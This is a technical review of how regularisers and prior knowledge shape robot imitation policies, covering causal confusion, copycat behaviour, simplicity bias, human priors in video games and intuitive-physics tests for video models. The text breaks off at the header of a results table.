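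Dropout sets randomly chosen inputs, or units inside a network, to zero during training. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) shows that, for linear regression, dropping inputs is equivalent to ridge regression after rescaling each input to the same size. The units of measurement therefore stop mattering, and the hand misses by 5 cm in either case. The paper also describes the older result that adding equal random noise to every input is equivalent to plain ridge regression. An engineer could make this prior more informed by adding ten times as much noise to the saucer's position as to the cup's, which would penalise $w_2^2$ 100 times as heavily.

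The table shows how far the hand misses the cup when the saucer moves 10 cm, assuming weak penalties and light dropout.

| Training method | Both positions in cm | Saucer in half-centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty, or gradient descent from zero | 5 cm | 8 cm |
| Adam from zero | 5 cm | 6.7 cm |
| Dropout on the inputs | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| L1 penalty | anything from 0 to 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Squared penalty, 99 times heavier on the saucer's weight | 0.1 cm | 0.4 cm |

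Only the method that deliberately treats the saucer differently comes close to the cup in both columns. The others can still be useful when the solutions they favour happen to suit the task. Wager and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 50 useful inputs, each active only 4% of the time, and 1,000 irrelevant inputs that were always active. Dropout penalises rarely active inputs less in such problems. On test cases where a useful input was active, dropout was right 73% of the time, compared with 66% for a squared penalty.

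For neural networks, the preference also depends on how the network represents a function. *High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Implicit Regularization* (2019) analyses a linear model in which each weight is the product of two trainable numbers. If these numbers start close to zero, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. The model can compute the same functions as before, but with the saucer measured in half-centimetres, it would now follow the saucer almost exclusively. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) studies networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. It finds that training only approximates the smallest-weight solution, and only under certain conditions. An engineer therefore cannot work out the implicit bias of a large policy trained on camera images the way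 one can for two weights.

### When the simpler solution is the wrong one

Experiments suggest that neural networks often learn simple functions rather than complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested its strength in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by joining a picture of a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Networks trained to tell the two classes apart relied entirely on the digit. Randomly swapping the photographs did not affect their answers, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The photographs were also informative, since a network trained on them alone was right 95.4% of the time. Squared penalties and dropout did not remove the effect, and neither did ensembles, because every network in them used only the digit.

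Shah and colleagues then used an artificial dataset in which a simple rule could classify 95% of cases correctly, while any of several more complicated rules could classify all of them. Networks trained on the complicated cues alone reached 100%. When the simple cue was also present, they relied only on it and stayed at about 95%, even after a search over settings that included the strength of weight decay. The bias towards the simple cue therefore outweighed evidence in the training data, rather than only deciding between rules that fit equally well.

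A robot that sees the table through a camera has to extract the two positions from the image, and one may be much easier to find than the other. If a glass cup stands on a bright red saucer, the average position of the red pixels gives the saucer's location, while locating the cup takes a far more complicated function. Simplicity bias then favours the saucer, and the hand may miss by the full 10 cm, twice as far as with the even split. With a red cup on a glass saucer, the same bias would lead the network to the right policy, because what is simple to learn depends on how the objects look, regardless of what the person wants the robot to do.

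Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when more data will overcome such a preference. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. The description has two parts, the length $L(p)$ of the predictor $p$ itself and the extra bits needed to correct its errors, which average $D(p)$ per example. With $N$ examples, an ideal learner minimises

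$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

Suppose the cup policy takes 100 bits more to describe than the saucer policy. If the saucer sat slightly off-centre in some demonstrations, the saucer policy might need an extra half bit per demonstration, and the cup policy would have the shorter total description after 200 demonstrations. If the saucer was always exactly under the cup, both policies have the same $D(p)$. The saucer policy then has the shorter total description at every $N$, so collecting more demonstrations of the same kind never helps.

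More data can make a policy less reliable. Marty and colleagues trained networks on images of coloured digits, each with a small watermark that could reveal which group of examples the image came from. Using the watermarks required memorising many patterns, so the theory, which treats networks as ideal compressors, predicted that networks would do so only with enough data to make the memorising worthwhile. The cues the networks used changed with the amount of data much as predicted. A robot policy trained on recordings from many laboratories could likewise learn to recognise each laboratory by its furniture and copy that laboratory's habits, which would not help in a new room. However, the images were partly artificial, and real networks may not behave like ideal compressors in other tasks.

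### No free lunch, and the reply

Some preference among solutions is unavoidable. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell showed in 1980 that a learner without any inductive bias can do no better than memorise its training examples (recounted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). Under one of the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible problems with two answers (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, 2023).

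Suppose the robot in the cup example faces four new scenes in which the cup and saucer stand apart, and it must go to one or the other in each. If the person could want either object in each scene, there are 16 possible combinations of wishes, all consistent with the original demonstrations. Averaged over the 16, a policy that always goes to the cup is right in two scenes out of four, and so is one that always goes to the saucer or one that tosses a coin. On this argument, no regulariser is better than any other without an assumption about which wishes are more likely.

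Goldblum and colleagues reply that real problems are unlike a random draw from all possible ones. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. At most one random string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, whereas real datasets compress well, and neural networks tend to favour compressible solutions. To show how general this tendency is, Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, such as flight-delay records, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised, although the images had no spatial structure. If real data are simple and networks tend to find simple solutions, those solutions should tend to be right.

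This reply removes most of the ambiguity about the cup. With 20 new scenes there are over a million possible combinations of wishes, and nearly all are arbitrary mixtures that no person would want. Only a few have short descriptions, such as "always the cup", "always the saucer" or "whichever is further left". A preference for simplicity rightly rules out the arbitrary mixtures, but it leaves both the cup rule and the saucer rule, and neither is clearly shorter. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish learning problems on which a learner generalises poorly from failures on inputs unlike the training data. Their argument mainly concerns the first, and a displaced saucer is an example of the second.

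The language used to describe the two rules determines which is shorter. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats any measure of complexity as a choice of description language, in which at most $2^k$ predictors can have descriptions of $k$ bits or fewer. The cup rule is short if the language has a single word for "the thing a person drinks from", while the saucer rule is short if it has one for "the lowest object on the table". Choosing the language is another way of stating a prior, and it requires the same knowledge the engineer needed to penalise $w_2$.

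A prior that may be wrong does less harm if data can correct it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends soft inductive biases, which keep a wide range of solutions available and mildly favour the simpler ones. Suppose the engineer penalises the saucer's weight, $w_2$, 99 times as heavily as the cup's, but the person actually wants the robot to collect saucers. If the overall penalty is weak, with a strength of 0.01 relative to squared errors in centimetres, one demonstration with the saucer 10 cm from the cup raises $w_2$ from 0.01 to 0.99. A policy that did not take the saucer as an input could never make this correction. Even with the soft penalty, though, the robot will keep reaching for the cup until it gets that demonstration.

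## Does regularisation stop imitation policies from using the wrong cues?

In experiments with imitation policies, generic regularisers such as dropout help in some tasks and do harm in others. A penalty that treats right and wrong cues alike can also suppress the cue the policy needs. Larger gains usually come from methods that use information about the wrong cue. In most of these experiments, the wrong cue is a trace of the demonstrator's previous action, which is difficult to rule out because it can predict the next action better than that action's true cause does.

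### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings of the road and the dashboard, except that the dashboard is covered for the second network. Both reach a low training error, but only the second drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the first network learns to brake only when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network never starts braking for a pedestrian.

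Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal that the network relies on the brake light, because a competent driver controlled the brake in those recordings. The light shows the most recent action, which was the driver's during training but is the network's own in use. The typical symptom of causal confusion is therefore that a policy performs worse when given more information.

To test for this symptom, de Haan and colleagues used five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged hopping robot (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, the policy received the previous action as an extra number or a small symbol in the image. In the other, random noise replaced the number, or the image had no symbol. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the policies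 without the previous action approached the expert's score. Those that received it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did.

The same thing can happen without a deliberately added cue. The paper reproduces results by Wang and colleagues for two driving policies in the video game GTA V, only one of which received the car's recent positions.

| Input | Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
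|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with the history predicted the demonstrator's actions better and drove about half as far.

### When the wrong cue predicts better

In Pong, too, the policy that received the previous action had lower held-out error but scored worse in the game. These are structural failures rather than ties, because the training objective favours the wrong policy.

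*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) gives the example of a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. Suppose the recording has 300 frames. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong in one frame, when the driver switches from the brake to the throttle. A policy that relies on the traffic light but misclassifies it in 2% of frames is wrong in six. Training therefore favours the copying policy, which would wait at the light forever. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem and expect it wherever successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer the previous action from its inputs.

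A regulariser that stops the copying will therefore usually raise held-out error. Measuring the error only when the driver changes action would reverse the ranking in this example, because the copying policy fails at every change.

### Masking inputs or searching for the causes

Any subset of a policy's $n$ inputs could be the true causes of the expert's action, which gives $2^n$ possibilities. De Haan and colleagues propose training a single network to learn a policy for every subset. Training hides a random selection of inputs in each example and gives the network a list of the visible ones. Afterwards, an engineer can choose any subset and run the matching policy.

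The simplest choice is to leave every input visible, which amounts to ordinary dropout. The alternative is to search for the best subset of inputs by trial. In each trial, the policy runs for one episode with some inputs hidden, and the algorithm records the total reward. A linear regression over these episodes estimates how much each input contributes to the reward, and the algorithm tries promising inputs more often. Both options can use the same trained network, so any difference comes from the information gained in the trials.

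On MountainCar and Hopper, dropout improved on plain behaviour cloning, but the search did significantly better. After tens of episodes, the search had identified the correct causes and closed most of the gap to the policies that never received the previous action. On the three Atari games, dropout helped only in UpNDown, while the search helped in all three, and in Pong and UpNDown it matched a policy trained on images without the symbol. Starting the search from the subsets that best explained the demonstrations, with a prior that favoured few causes, helped early on in MountainCar but made little difference in Hopper.

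The demonstrations could not have replaced the trials. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's current action, which was more than one true cause (0.377 bits) and slightly less than the other (0.707 bits). Standard methods for finding causes in recorded data check whether a variable still predicts the action once the preceding state and action are known. All three variables scored below 0.03 bits on that test, which would wrongly suggest that none of them was a cause.

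The search also depends on inputs that separate the right cue from the wrong one. When the researchers mixed the three MountainCar inputs by a fixed rotation, the reward after 30 trial episodes fell from −137 to −145. When the search used 20 questions to the expert instead of trials, the reward fell from −140 to −165. After the rotation, each input contains some of the previous action and some of the true causes, so hiding an input removes useful information along with the wrong cue. For the Atari games, another network first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, and this compression alone reduced performance somewhat.

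Later comparisons were less favourable. Wen and colleagues gave the search 100 trial episodes, and it scored below plain cloning on all four tasks where they could run it. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 27 Atari games. Without trials, it did slightly worse than plain cloning on average, and trials improved it only slightly. Both groups suspect that the compressed features did not separate the causes well enough. The method can be used without knowing which cue is wrong, but it requires separable features, a reward signal and trials in which the policy is allowed to fail.

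### Removing traces of the previous action

Wen and colleagues instead assume from the start that the previous action is the wrong cue. They tested this on six simulated bodies, giving each policy joint positions from the last two time steps but no velocities. A policy needs both sets of positions to estimate how fast the joints are moving, but it can also infer the previous action from them.

To check for copying, the researchers trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. For Hopper, the squared error was 0.0086 on the expert's actions and 0.0011 on the cloned policy's, so the clone's actions were much easier to predict from its earlier ones. One simulated walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Some simulated cheetahs never started moving, which was also common in Cowling's experiments.

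The method splits the policy into an encoder, which turns the observations into features, and a decoder, which turns the features into an action. A third network, called the adversary, tries to work out the previous action from the features, while the encoder learns to make this difficult. Removing everything related to the previous action would go too far, because successive actions are often nearly the same and the features would then say little about the current one. The adversary therefore also receives the current action, so the encoder has a reason to remove only what the current action does not already reveal. The full training objective is

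$$\min_{E,F}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(F(e_t),a_t)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)-\alpha\,\ell(D(\mu_t,a_t),a_{t-1})\Big]$$

Here $E$ is the encoder, $F$ is the decoder, $D$ is the adversary and $a_t$ is the current action. The encoder produces average features $\mu_t$ and adds noise to get $e_t$. The first term is the ordinary prediction error. The middle term is an information bottleneck, a generic regulariser that penalises each bit of information passing from the encoder to the decoder, regardless of its content. The last term rewards the encoder when the adversary fails.

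The table gives average rewards over five seeds. Dropout here randomly hides parts of the earlier observation.

| Task | Latest moment only | Two moments | With dropout | With bottleneck | With adversary | With both | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 830 | 2030 | 1970 | 2150 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 473 | 683 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 638 | 696 | 671 | 4963 |
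| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −80 | −70 | −57 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 283 | 962 | 929 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 1260 | 1260 | 1250 | 1336 |

Dropout lowered the reward on five of the six tasks, probably because hiding the earlier positions also hides the velocities. The bottleneck raised the reward on five, even though it does not identify which cue is wrong. That result may not hold for other cues, because a bottleneck keeps whatever predicts the action in the fewest bits, and a brake light that is either on or off takes only one. The adversary improved on plain cloning in all six tasks, and adding the bottleneck helped considerably in Hopper and Walker2d. The reward on Humanoid remained far below the expert's with every method, so copying was not the only problem there.

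The Hopper results confirm that held-out accuracy has to fall. With the adversary alone, the squared error on held-out demonstrations rose about tenfold, from 0.00089 to 0.00948, while the reward more than doubled. An engineer choosing between the policies by held-out error would have kept the one that copies. When the adversary did not receive the current action, the error rose further, to 0.01462, and the policy earned less reward.

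People using this method have to know that the previous action is the wrong cue. They also need a record of that action, which the demonstrations already contain. The method worked much less well with images, for which Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement.

*Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information* (Seo, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same knowledge without an adversary. Its method, Past Action Leakage Regularisation, adds a penalty based on conditional independence. Two quantities are conditionally independent if, once a third is known, neither gives any further information about the other. The adversary described above is used to enforce a condition of this kind, that the features should reveal nothing about the previous action beyond what the current action reveals. Seo and colleagues compare ways to estimate conditional independence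 and recommend a kernel method, which uses similarities between pairs of examples. They report significantly better results than earlier related methods on benchmark datasets.

Large datasets do not remove the copycat problem by themselves. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) tested a self-driving planner trained on about 487,000 traffic scenes. The planner predicts six possible paths from a map and one second of movement. In simulation, it reached the original driver's destination in 51.0% of scenes. The researchers then kept the first second unchanged but assigned other plausible destinations, such as one that required a left turn. The planner reached its destination in 20.6% of this larger set of scenes.

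That comparison is unfair, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because the planner follows its most probable path regardless of the destination. When they instead chose the path ending nearest the destination at each step, the figure rose to 30.8%. They did not test a regulariser, but they added a reinforcement-learning component that received the destination and a reward for reaching it. With this component, the car arrived in 49.6% of scenes, but collisions rose from 15.6% to 22.3% and driving off the road rose from 8.9% to 26.8%.

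### Hiding whole objects

An engineer may not know which part of a camera image is misleading. Park and colleagues found that a policy trained on ordinary Pong images relied on the score at the top of the screen. That policy played poorly whether or not the score was visible, while a policy trained with the score hidden played well in both cases.

Their method, OREO, randomly hides whole objects during training. A separate network first learns to compress the game images by describing each region with one of 512 codes. Regions that look alike tend to receive the same code, so the paddles may share one code and the score may have another. While the policy trains, OREO switches off each code with a probability of one half, which hides every region that carries it. Ordinary dropout hides individual features, so neighbouring features can still reveal the same object.

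The researchers added the previous action to the images of 27 Atari games and trained each method eight times per game. In the scores below, 0% is random play and 100% is human play.

| Method | What it changes during training | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | Nothing | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| Dropout | Hides individual features | 79.0% | 47.4% |
| DropBlock | Hides blocks of features | 91.7% | 49.8% |
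| Cutout | Hides a square of the image | 69.5% | 42.0% |
| Random shift | Moves the image slightly | 88.1% | 47.6% |
| OREO | Hides all regions with the same code | 105.6% | 51.2% |

OREO improved on plain cloning in 25 of the 27 games. A few games account for much of the difference in mean score, and the median rose by only seven points. Dropout improved scores in 21 games, mostly by small amounts. With dropout, the average score in Pong rose from 3.2 to 10.2, although dropout had not helped there in earlier experiments by de Haan and colleagues. They had applied it to compressed image features rather than to the policy's own features, so even for one game the benefit of a generic regulariser can depend on details such as where it is applied.

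OREO can be used without knowing which object is misleading. It relies on the assumptions that the wrong cue looks different from the right one and that a policy should not depend heavily on any single object. For the cup and saucer, this would probably give the same result as dropout on the two positions, with the hand aiming halfway between them. That is better than following the saucer completely, which may explain why OREO helps when the policy would otherwise follow the wrong cue. Aiming halfway would not be enough for a robot that has to ignore the saucer. OREO also lost its advantage over dropout with only five demonstrations, because the network that assigns the codes had too little data.

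Park and colleagues also trained policies on 150 demonstrations of simulated driving. On routes with one turn, the success rate rose from 43% with plain cloning to 59% with dropout and 70% with OREO. On longer routes with traffic, the rates were 18%, 26% and 30%. Dropout alone achieved more than half of OREO's improvement on each of the four driving tasks. However, the researchers did not add a wrong cue to these images, so some of the benefit may come from less overfitting to a small dataset.

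There is little controlled evidence on how generic regularisers affect robot policies. The main comparisons, by de Haan, Wen, Park and their colleagues, all include dropout, but only Wen and colleagues test an information bottleneck, and none varies weight decay. They also use only games and simulators. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how much weight decay or dropout would help a real robot arm with cameras when the lighting or the objects change.

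### Following the demonstrator's gaze

People usually look at what matters for their next action, so a recording of their eye movements can indicate which parts of an image a policy should use. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded eye movements during 1,160 minutes of play on 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. For each image, they made a map that is bright where the person looked around that moment and dark elsewhere. They then trained the policy with the usual prediction error plus a penalty for differences between this map and the regions where the policy's image features are most active. The trained policy does not need an eye tracker.

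The table compares average scores over eight trained models per game with those of plain cloning. Gaze-guided dropout, an earlier method, uses the gaze recordings to decide which features to hide.

| Method | Ordinary games: mean gain (median) | Previous action on screen: mean gain (median) |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% (9.9%) | 11.3% (7.0%) |
| Gaze-guided dropout | 9.6% (7.1%) | 17.9% (15.8%) |
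| Gaze penalty | 13.0% (8.8%) | 27.1% (21.5%) |
| Gaze penalty and OREO | 21.9% (16.1%) | 29.3% (25.4%) |
| Gaze penalty and gaze-guided dropout | 22.7% (21.2%) | 32.7% (27.0%) |

The abstract's much larger figure of 179% compares these gains with other methods' gains, not the scores. The gaze penalty had its clearest advantage over OREO when a symbol on screen showed the previous action, as one would expect if players rarely look at the symbol.

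The gaze penalty did not always fully restore performance. In the game Qbert, showing the previous action reduced the plain policy's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and the gaze penalty raised it to 5,840, recovering 44% of the loss. In Frostbite, the penalty recovered 92%. In the driving simulator, it improved the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones, but these results come from one trained model per method. Collecting enough gaze data may be manageable, since in two Atari games the method still worked reasonably well with gaze recordings for only 20% of the demonstrations.

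The demonstrator doesn't have to name the wrong cue, but they must not look at it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that people get distracted, and a driver may well glance at the dashboard. Gaze also shows where the relevant information is, but not which property matters. Someone who looks at a green ball may care about its shape or its colour, and someone who looks at a cup on a saucer is looking at both objects. The method is also not designed for the copycat problem across several frames, because an object's movement can reveal the previous action even when the person is looking in the right place.

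### Comparing different settings

A wrong cue may predict the right action in one kitchen but not in another, while the true cause should predict it in both. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) applies this idea to a form of imitation learning in which the policy trains by acting in a simulator. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's. The policy is rewarded when the discriminator classes its behaviour as the expert's. If the discriminator relies on an irrelevant detail of the demonstrations, the policy is rewarded for reproducing it.

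The regulariser adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss for each setting $e$, such as each expert or each kitchen:

$$\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}\,L^{e}(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \quad\text{at } w=1$$

Here $\Phi$ is the discriminator's output, $L^e$ is its loss in setting $e$, and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient is zero only when scaling the output slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that setting. If a cue is reliable in one kitchen and unreliable in another, the best weight for it differs between the two, so a discriminator that relies on it is penalised in at least one of them.

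On four simulated walking and running tasks, the penalty raised the average reward in all 16 comparisons with the unregularised method. In the best case, an ant-like robot's reward rose from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304, although results varied widely between runs. These tasks had no deliberately added irrelevant cue, so the gains may come from more stable training rather than less reliance on irrelevant cues.

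A navigation task tests the idea more directly, because the experts passed through different intermediate goals. The penalty improved the average reward in 16 of 32 comparisons and reduced it in the other 16, although Ovinnikov and Buhmann describe a consistent benefit. The comparisons covered four penalty strengths, four training schedules and two imitation methods.

The method assumes that the data come from different settings and that the cue's usefulness differs between them, but nobody has to name the wrong cue or label which data came from which setting. The same penalty would have no effect on the cup-and-saucer policy if every saucer in every kitchen stood directly under its cup. A policy that followed the saucer would then make no errors in any kitchen, and its penalty would be zero, the same as for a policy that followed the cup.

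## What prior knowledge do people bring to physical tasks, and why is it hard to write down?

A person who watched the demonstrations with the cup and saucer would almost certainly conclude that the cup was the target, because people know what cups are for. The demonstrations alone don't show this, since the two objects were always together. To give a robot the same advantage, engineers have to find out what this knowledge consists of and get it into the machine.

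### Hiding what players know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people depend on prior knowledge by making it useless. They built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and takes it to a door. Players knew only that they should use the arrow keys and finish quickly. They saw no score, and dying sent them back to the start.

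The researchers then redrew the game several times. Each new version kept the same layout, rules and shortest route but hid some of the clues that players use to interpret the picture. One kind of clue was affordances, the actions an object makes possible, such as climbing a ladder or standing on a platform. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| What the game hid | How it looked | Mean time | Mean deaths |
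|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary pictures | 1.8 min | 3.3 |
| Object meanings | Plain coloured blocks instead of keys, spikes and so on | 4.3 min | 11.1 |
| Affordances | Empty space filled with textures resembling platforms and ladders | 4.7 min | 10.7 |
| Affordances and visual similarity | As above, with a different texture for every platform and ladder | 7.6 min | 14.8 |
| Object meanings and which things are objects | Coloured blocks everywhere, most of them meaningless | 7.7 min | 20.2 |
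| All of these | All the changes together | about 20 min | about 40 |

Players used the meanings of objects to work out what to do and in which order. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did when both were plain blocks. When the objects had misleading meanings, with spikes that looked like ice cream and ladders that looked like fire, players needed 6.1 minutes, significantly longer than with plain blocks.

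Dubey and colleagues conclude that general knowledge, such as the idea that distinct objects are worth investigating and that similar things behave alike, matters more than specific knowledge about keys or ladders. The times support this ranking less clearly than they seem to, because the games that hid general knowledge also hid other clues. Hiding which things were objects added 3.4 minutes to a game that already lacked meanings. Hiding affordances added 2.9 minutes to the original game, and hiding similarity as well added another 2.9. There is stronger evidence that the losses compound. If the four delays added up, the last version would have taken about 13.5 minutes instead of 20, which suggests that players who lose one kind of clue normally fall back on another. Many players also gave up on that version, so 20 minutes may understate its difficulty.

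For comparison, the researchers trained a reinforcement-learning agent that receives extra reward for reaching situations it cannot yet predict. The full game was too large for the agent, so it played a simpler one that people finished in just under a minute and about 3,000 key presses. People took twice as long when this game was redrawn with uninformative textures, while the agent needed about 4 million actions with either version. Hiding meanings, objects or affordances made no significant difference to the agent, but hiding visual similarity nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image and so treats similar-looking things alike. Because the people had years of prior experience and the agent had none, the comparison does not show that people learn a thousand times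 faster.

A screen game is a good test of how people interpret a scene and decide what to try, but a much weaker test of how they handle real objects. Pressing a key always works, whereas a grip can slip, and players can't feel the weight or surface of anything on the screen. A fall sets the player back only a few seconds, so people can experiment in ways they would not with a pan of hot oil. Some of the players' prior knowledge was also of conventions found mainly in games. Two other versions came slightly closer to testing physical skill, although steering with four keys is still very different from using a hand. Turning the screen so that gravity pulled sideways raised the mean time to about 3 minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys.

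### What infants expect of objects

Developmental psychologists trace part of this knowledge to infancy. Elizabeth Spelke proposes that infants have core knowledge, a small set of expectations about how the world works that nobody has to teach them. Jaiswal and Srivastava (2024), in *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors*, summarise how infants use it to pick out objects: an object's parts move together, it moves separately from its surroundings, it affects other objects by touching them, and it keeps its shape and size as it moves.

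*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) describes four principles that come from this research. Permanence means an object continues to exist when nobody can see it. Immutability means it keeps its shape and structure. Continuity means it moves along an unbroken path. Solidity means two objects cannot pass through each other.

Infants cannot say what they expect, so psychologists show them a possible event and an impossible one and measure how long they look at each. Longer looking at the impossible event suggests that it violated an expectation. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, cite decades of such work showing that infants under one year old know about object permanence and continuity. Total looking time can miss such expectations, though. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, describe a 2016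 experiment in which infants' sensitivity to an unexpected event showed in how long they looked at particular regions, but not in their total looking time.

Children acquire other knowledge later. Dubey and colleagues, citing the developmental literature, report that infants expect objects to move as connected wholes at about 2 months and group things by similarity at 3 to 5 months. At about 18 months they can distinguish between a cliff and a step they could walk down, and only at 18 to 24 months do they recognise individual objects quickly and accurately.

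A robot with core knowledge could rule out many policies that fit its demonstrations. It would not treat a cup as gone when a cereal box hid it, or plan to move its arm through the table. But core knowledge would not resolve the ambiguity about the cup and saucer. The robot would know that both are solid objects that persist and can be separated, but not which one to follow. People choose the cup because they know how it is used, which a child has to learn from a particular household and culture.

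Knowledge about use can also be wrong for the task. Dubey and colleagues built a small game with a robot, a princess and several rewards hidden in empty space. All the human players assumed that the princess was the goal, went straight to her and ended the game. Their prior knowledge led them to a single, wrong answer, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

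### Why the knowledge resists encoding

Jaiswal and Srivastava wrote some core knowledge into a program that plays arcade games. To find out which object it controls, the program looks for one that is unlike all the others, then for one that never leaves the screen, and finally for one that moves consistently when it presses a key. It sorts the remaining objects into a few categories, such as static objects and dangerous moving ones, and learns by trial and error how to respond to each. In a version of Space Invaders, it reached the maximum score of 1 both before and after the researchers changed the colours, sizes or pictures of the objects. A standard deep reinforcement-learning program that learned from the raw image scored 0.51, falling to about 0.3 after these changes. Random play scored 0.27.

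The hand-written knowledge clearly helped, but it did not cover everything. When the enemies started in partly random positions, the score of Jaiswal and Srivastava's program fell from 1 to 0.42. The program was also given a list of the objects, so it never had to find them in an image. For a robot in a kitchen, compiling that list is much of the work. An engineer might write the rule "pick up a mug by its handle", but the camera supplies only brightness and colour values, and in soapy water the handle may be a few grey pixels between the bubbles. Some other part of the system has to recognise those pixels as a handle. If it picks out the rim of a bowl instead, the robot will reach for the bowl, even though the rule is correct.

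Much physical knowledge is also tacit: people can use it but not explain it. Almost anyone can take an egg out of its box without breaking or dropping it. They might say they squeeze "gently", but that doesn't specify how many newtons a gripper should apply or how quickly it should tighten when the shell begins to slip. People find the right force by feel, and many could not describe what they felt. An engineer can measure the force with a sensor, but a measurement from a dry egg may be wrong for a wet one.

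Even knowledge that people can put into words often holds only in some contexts. A robot should leave a damp towel on a bathroom rail but remove it from a bed. It may carry an empty cup at any angle but must keep a full one upright. An engineer can add conditions to each rule, but the robot must then be able to perceive whether each condition holds, such as whether an opaque cup contains coffee.

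Even the basic principles have exceptions. Solid objects do not pass through each other, yet a fork goes into a boiled potato. Objects keep their shape, but dough does not, and a sugar cube dissolves in hot tea. Some exceptions have exceptions of their own, since a fork will not go into a frozen potato. A mild preference of the kind Wilson recommends can accommodate such exceptions, but only once they appear in the data.

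People also leave out things they could easily explain, because they seem too obvious to mention. Someone who asks a robot to clear the table after dinner does not add that the tablecloth should stay, or that the half-finished crossword is not rubbish. The engineer who writes the robot's objective shares most of the same assumptions, so may not notice that any are missing. Unstated knowledge is therefore a direct source of the gap between intentions and training that D'Amour and Heller describe. Some researchers try to recover such preferences by having the robot question people or observe their choices.

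Some prior knowledge is easier to write down than the rest. Engineers can state the geometry of a rotation or the equations of motion for a robot arm exactly, and can sometimes build them into the network. They have no comparable formula for what a household object is for or what its owner would object to.

### Learning physics by watching

If people cannot write their knowledge down, machines might learn it from video, which shows many objects falling, colliding and disappearing behind other things. One approach is to train a network to predict missing or future parts of a video. Meta's V-JEPA predicts the features that another part of the network computes for the missing part, rather than its pixels, so it does not need to reproduce irrelevant details.

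Researchers test such models with the method psychologists use for infants, but measure prediction error instead of looking time. The model processes two matched videos, one physically possible and one impossible, and is scored as correct if its error is higher on the impossible one. Guessing would therefore score 50%.

Some models do very well on older tests with simple scenes. Bordes and colleagues report that V-JEPA was right on 98.3% of pairs in IntPhys, a set of plain animations. In *Back to the Features*, Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) report that their own video model, DINO-world, scored 91.3% on IntPhys but lower on two similar tests, GRASP (76.0%) and InfLevel (63.7%). More varied training data helped. On IntPhys, a version trained only on city driving scored 66.7%, one trained on clips of people handling objects scored 79.3%, and one trained on about 66 million web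 videos scored 90.6%. Baldassarre and colleagues treat these tests as a sanity check because the results are noisy and the scenes differ greatly from the training videos.

IntPhys 2 is a harder test, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by bricks, and it either continues straight on or changes direction. Rolling straight on is normal when the path is clear and impossible when it is blocked, so a model cannot succeed just by associating one kind of movement with impossible events. The table gives the accuracy that Bordes and colleagues report.

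| Model or group | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
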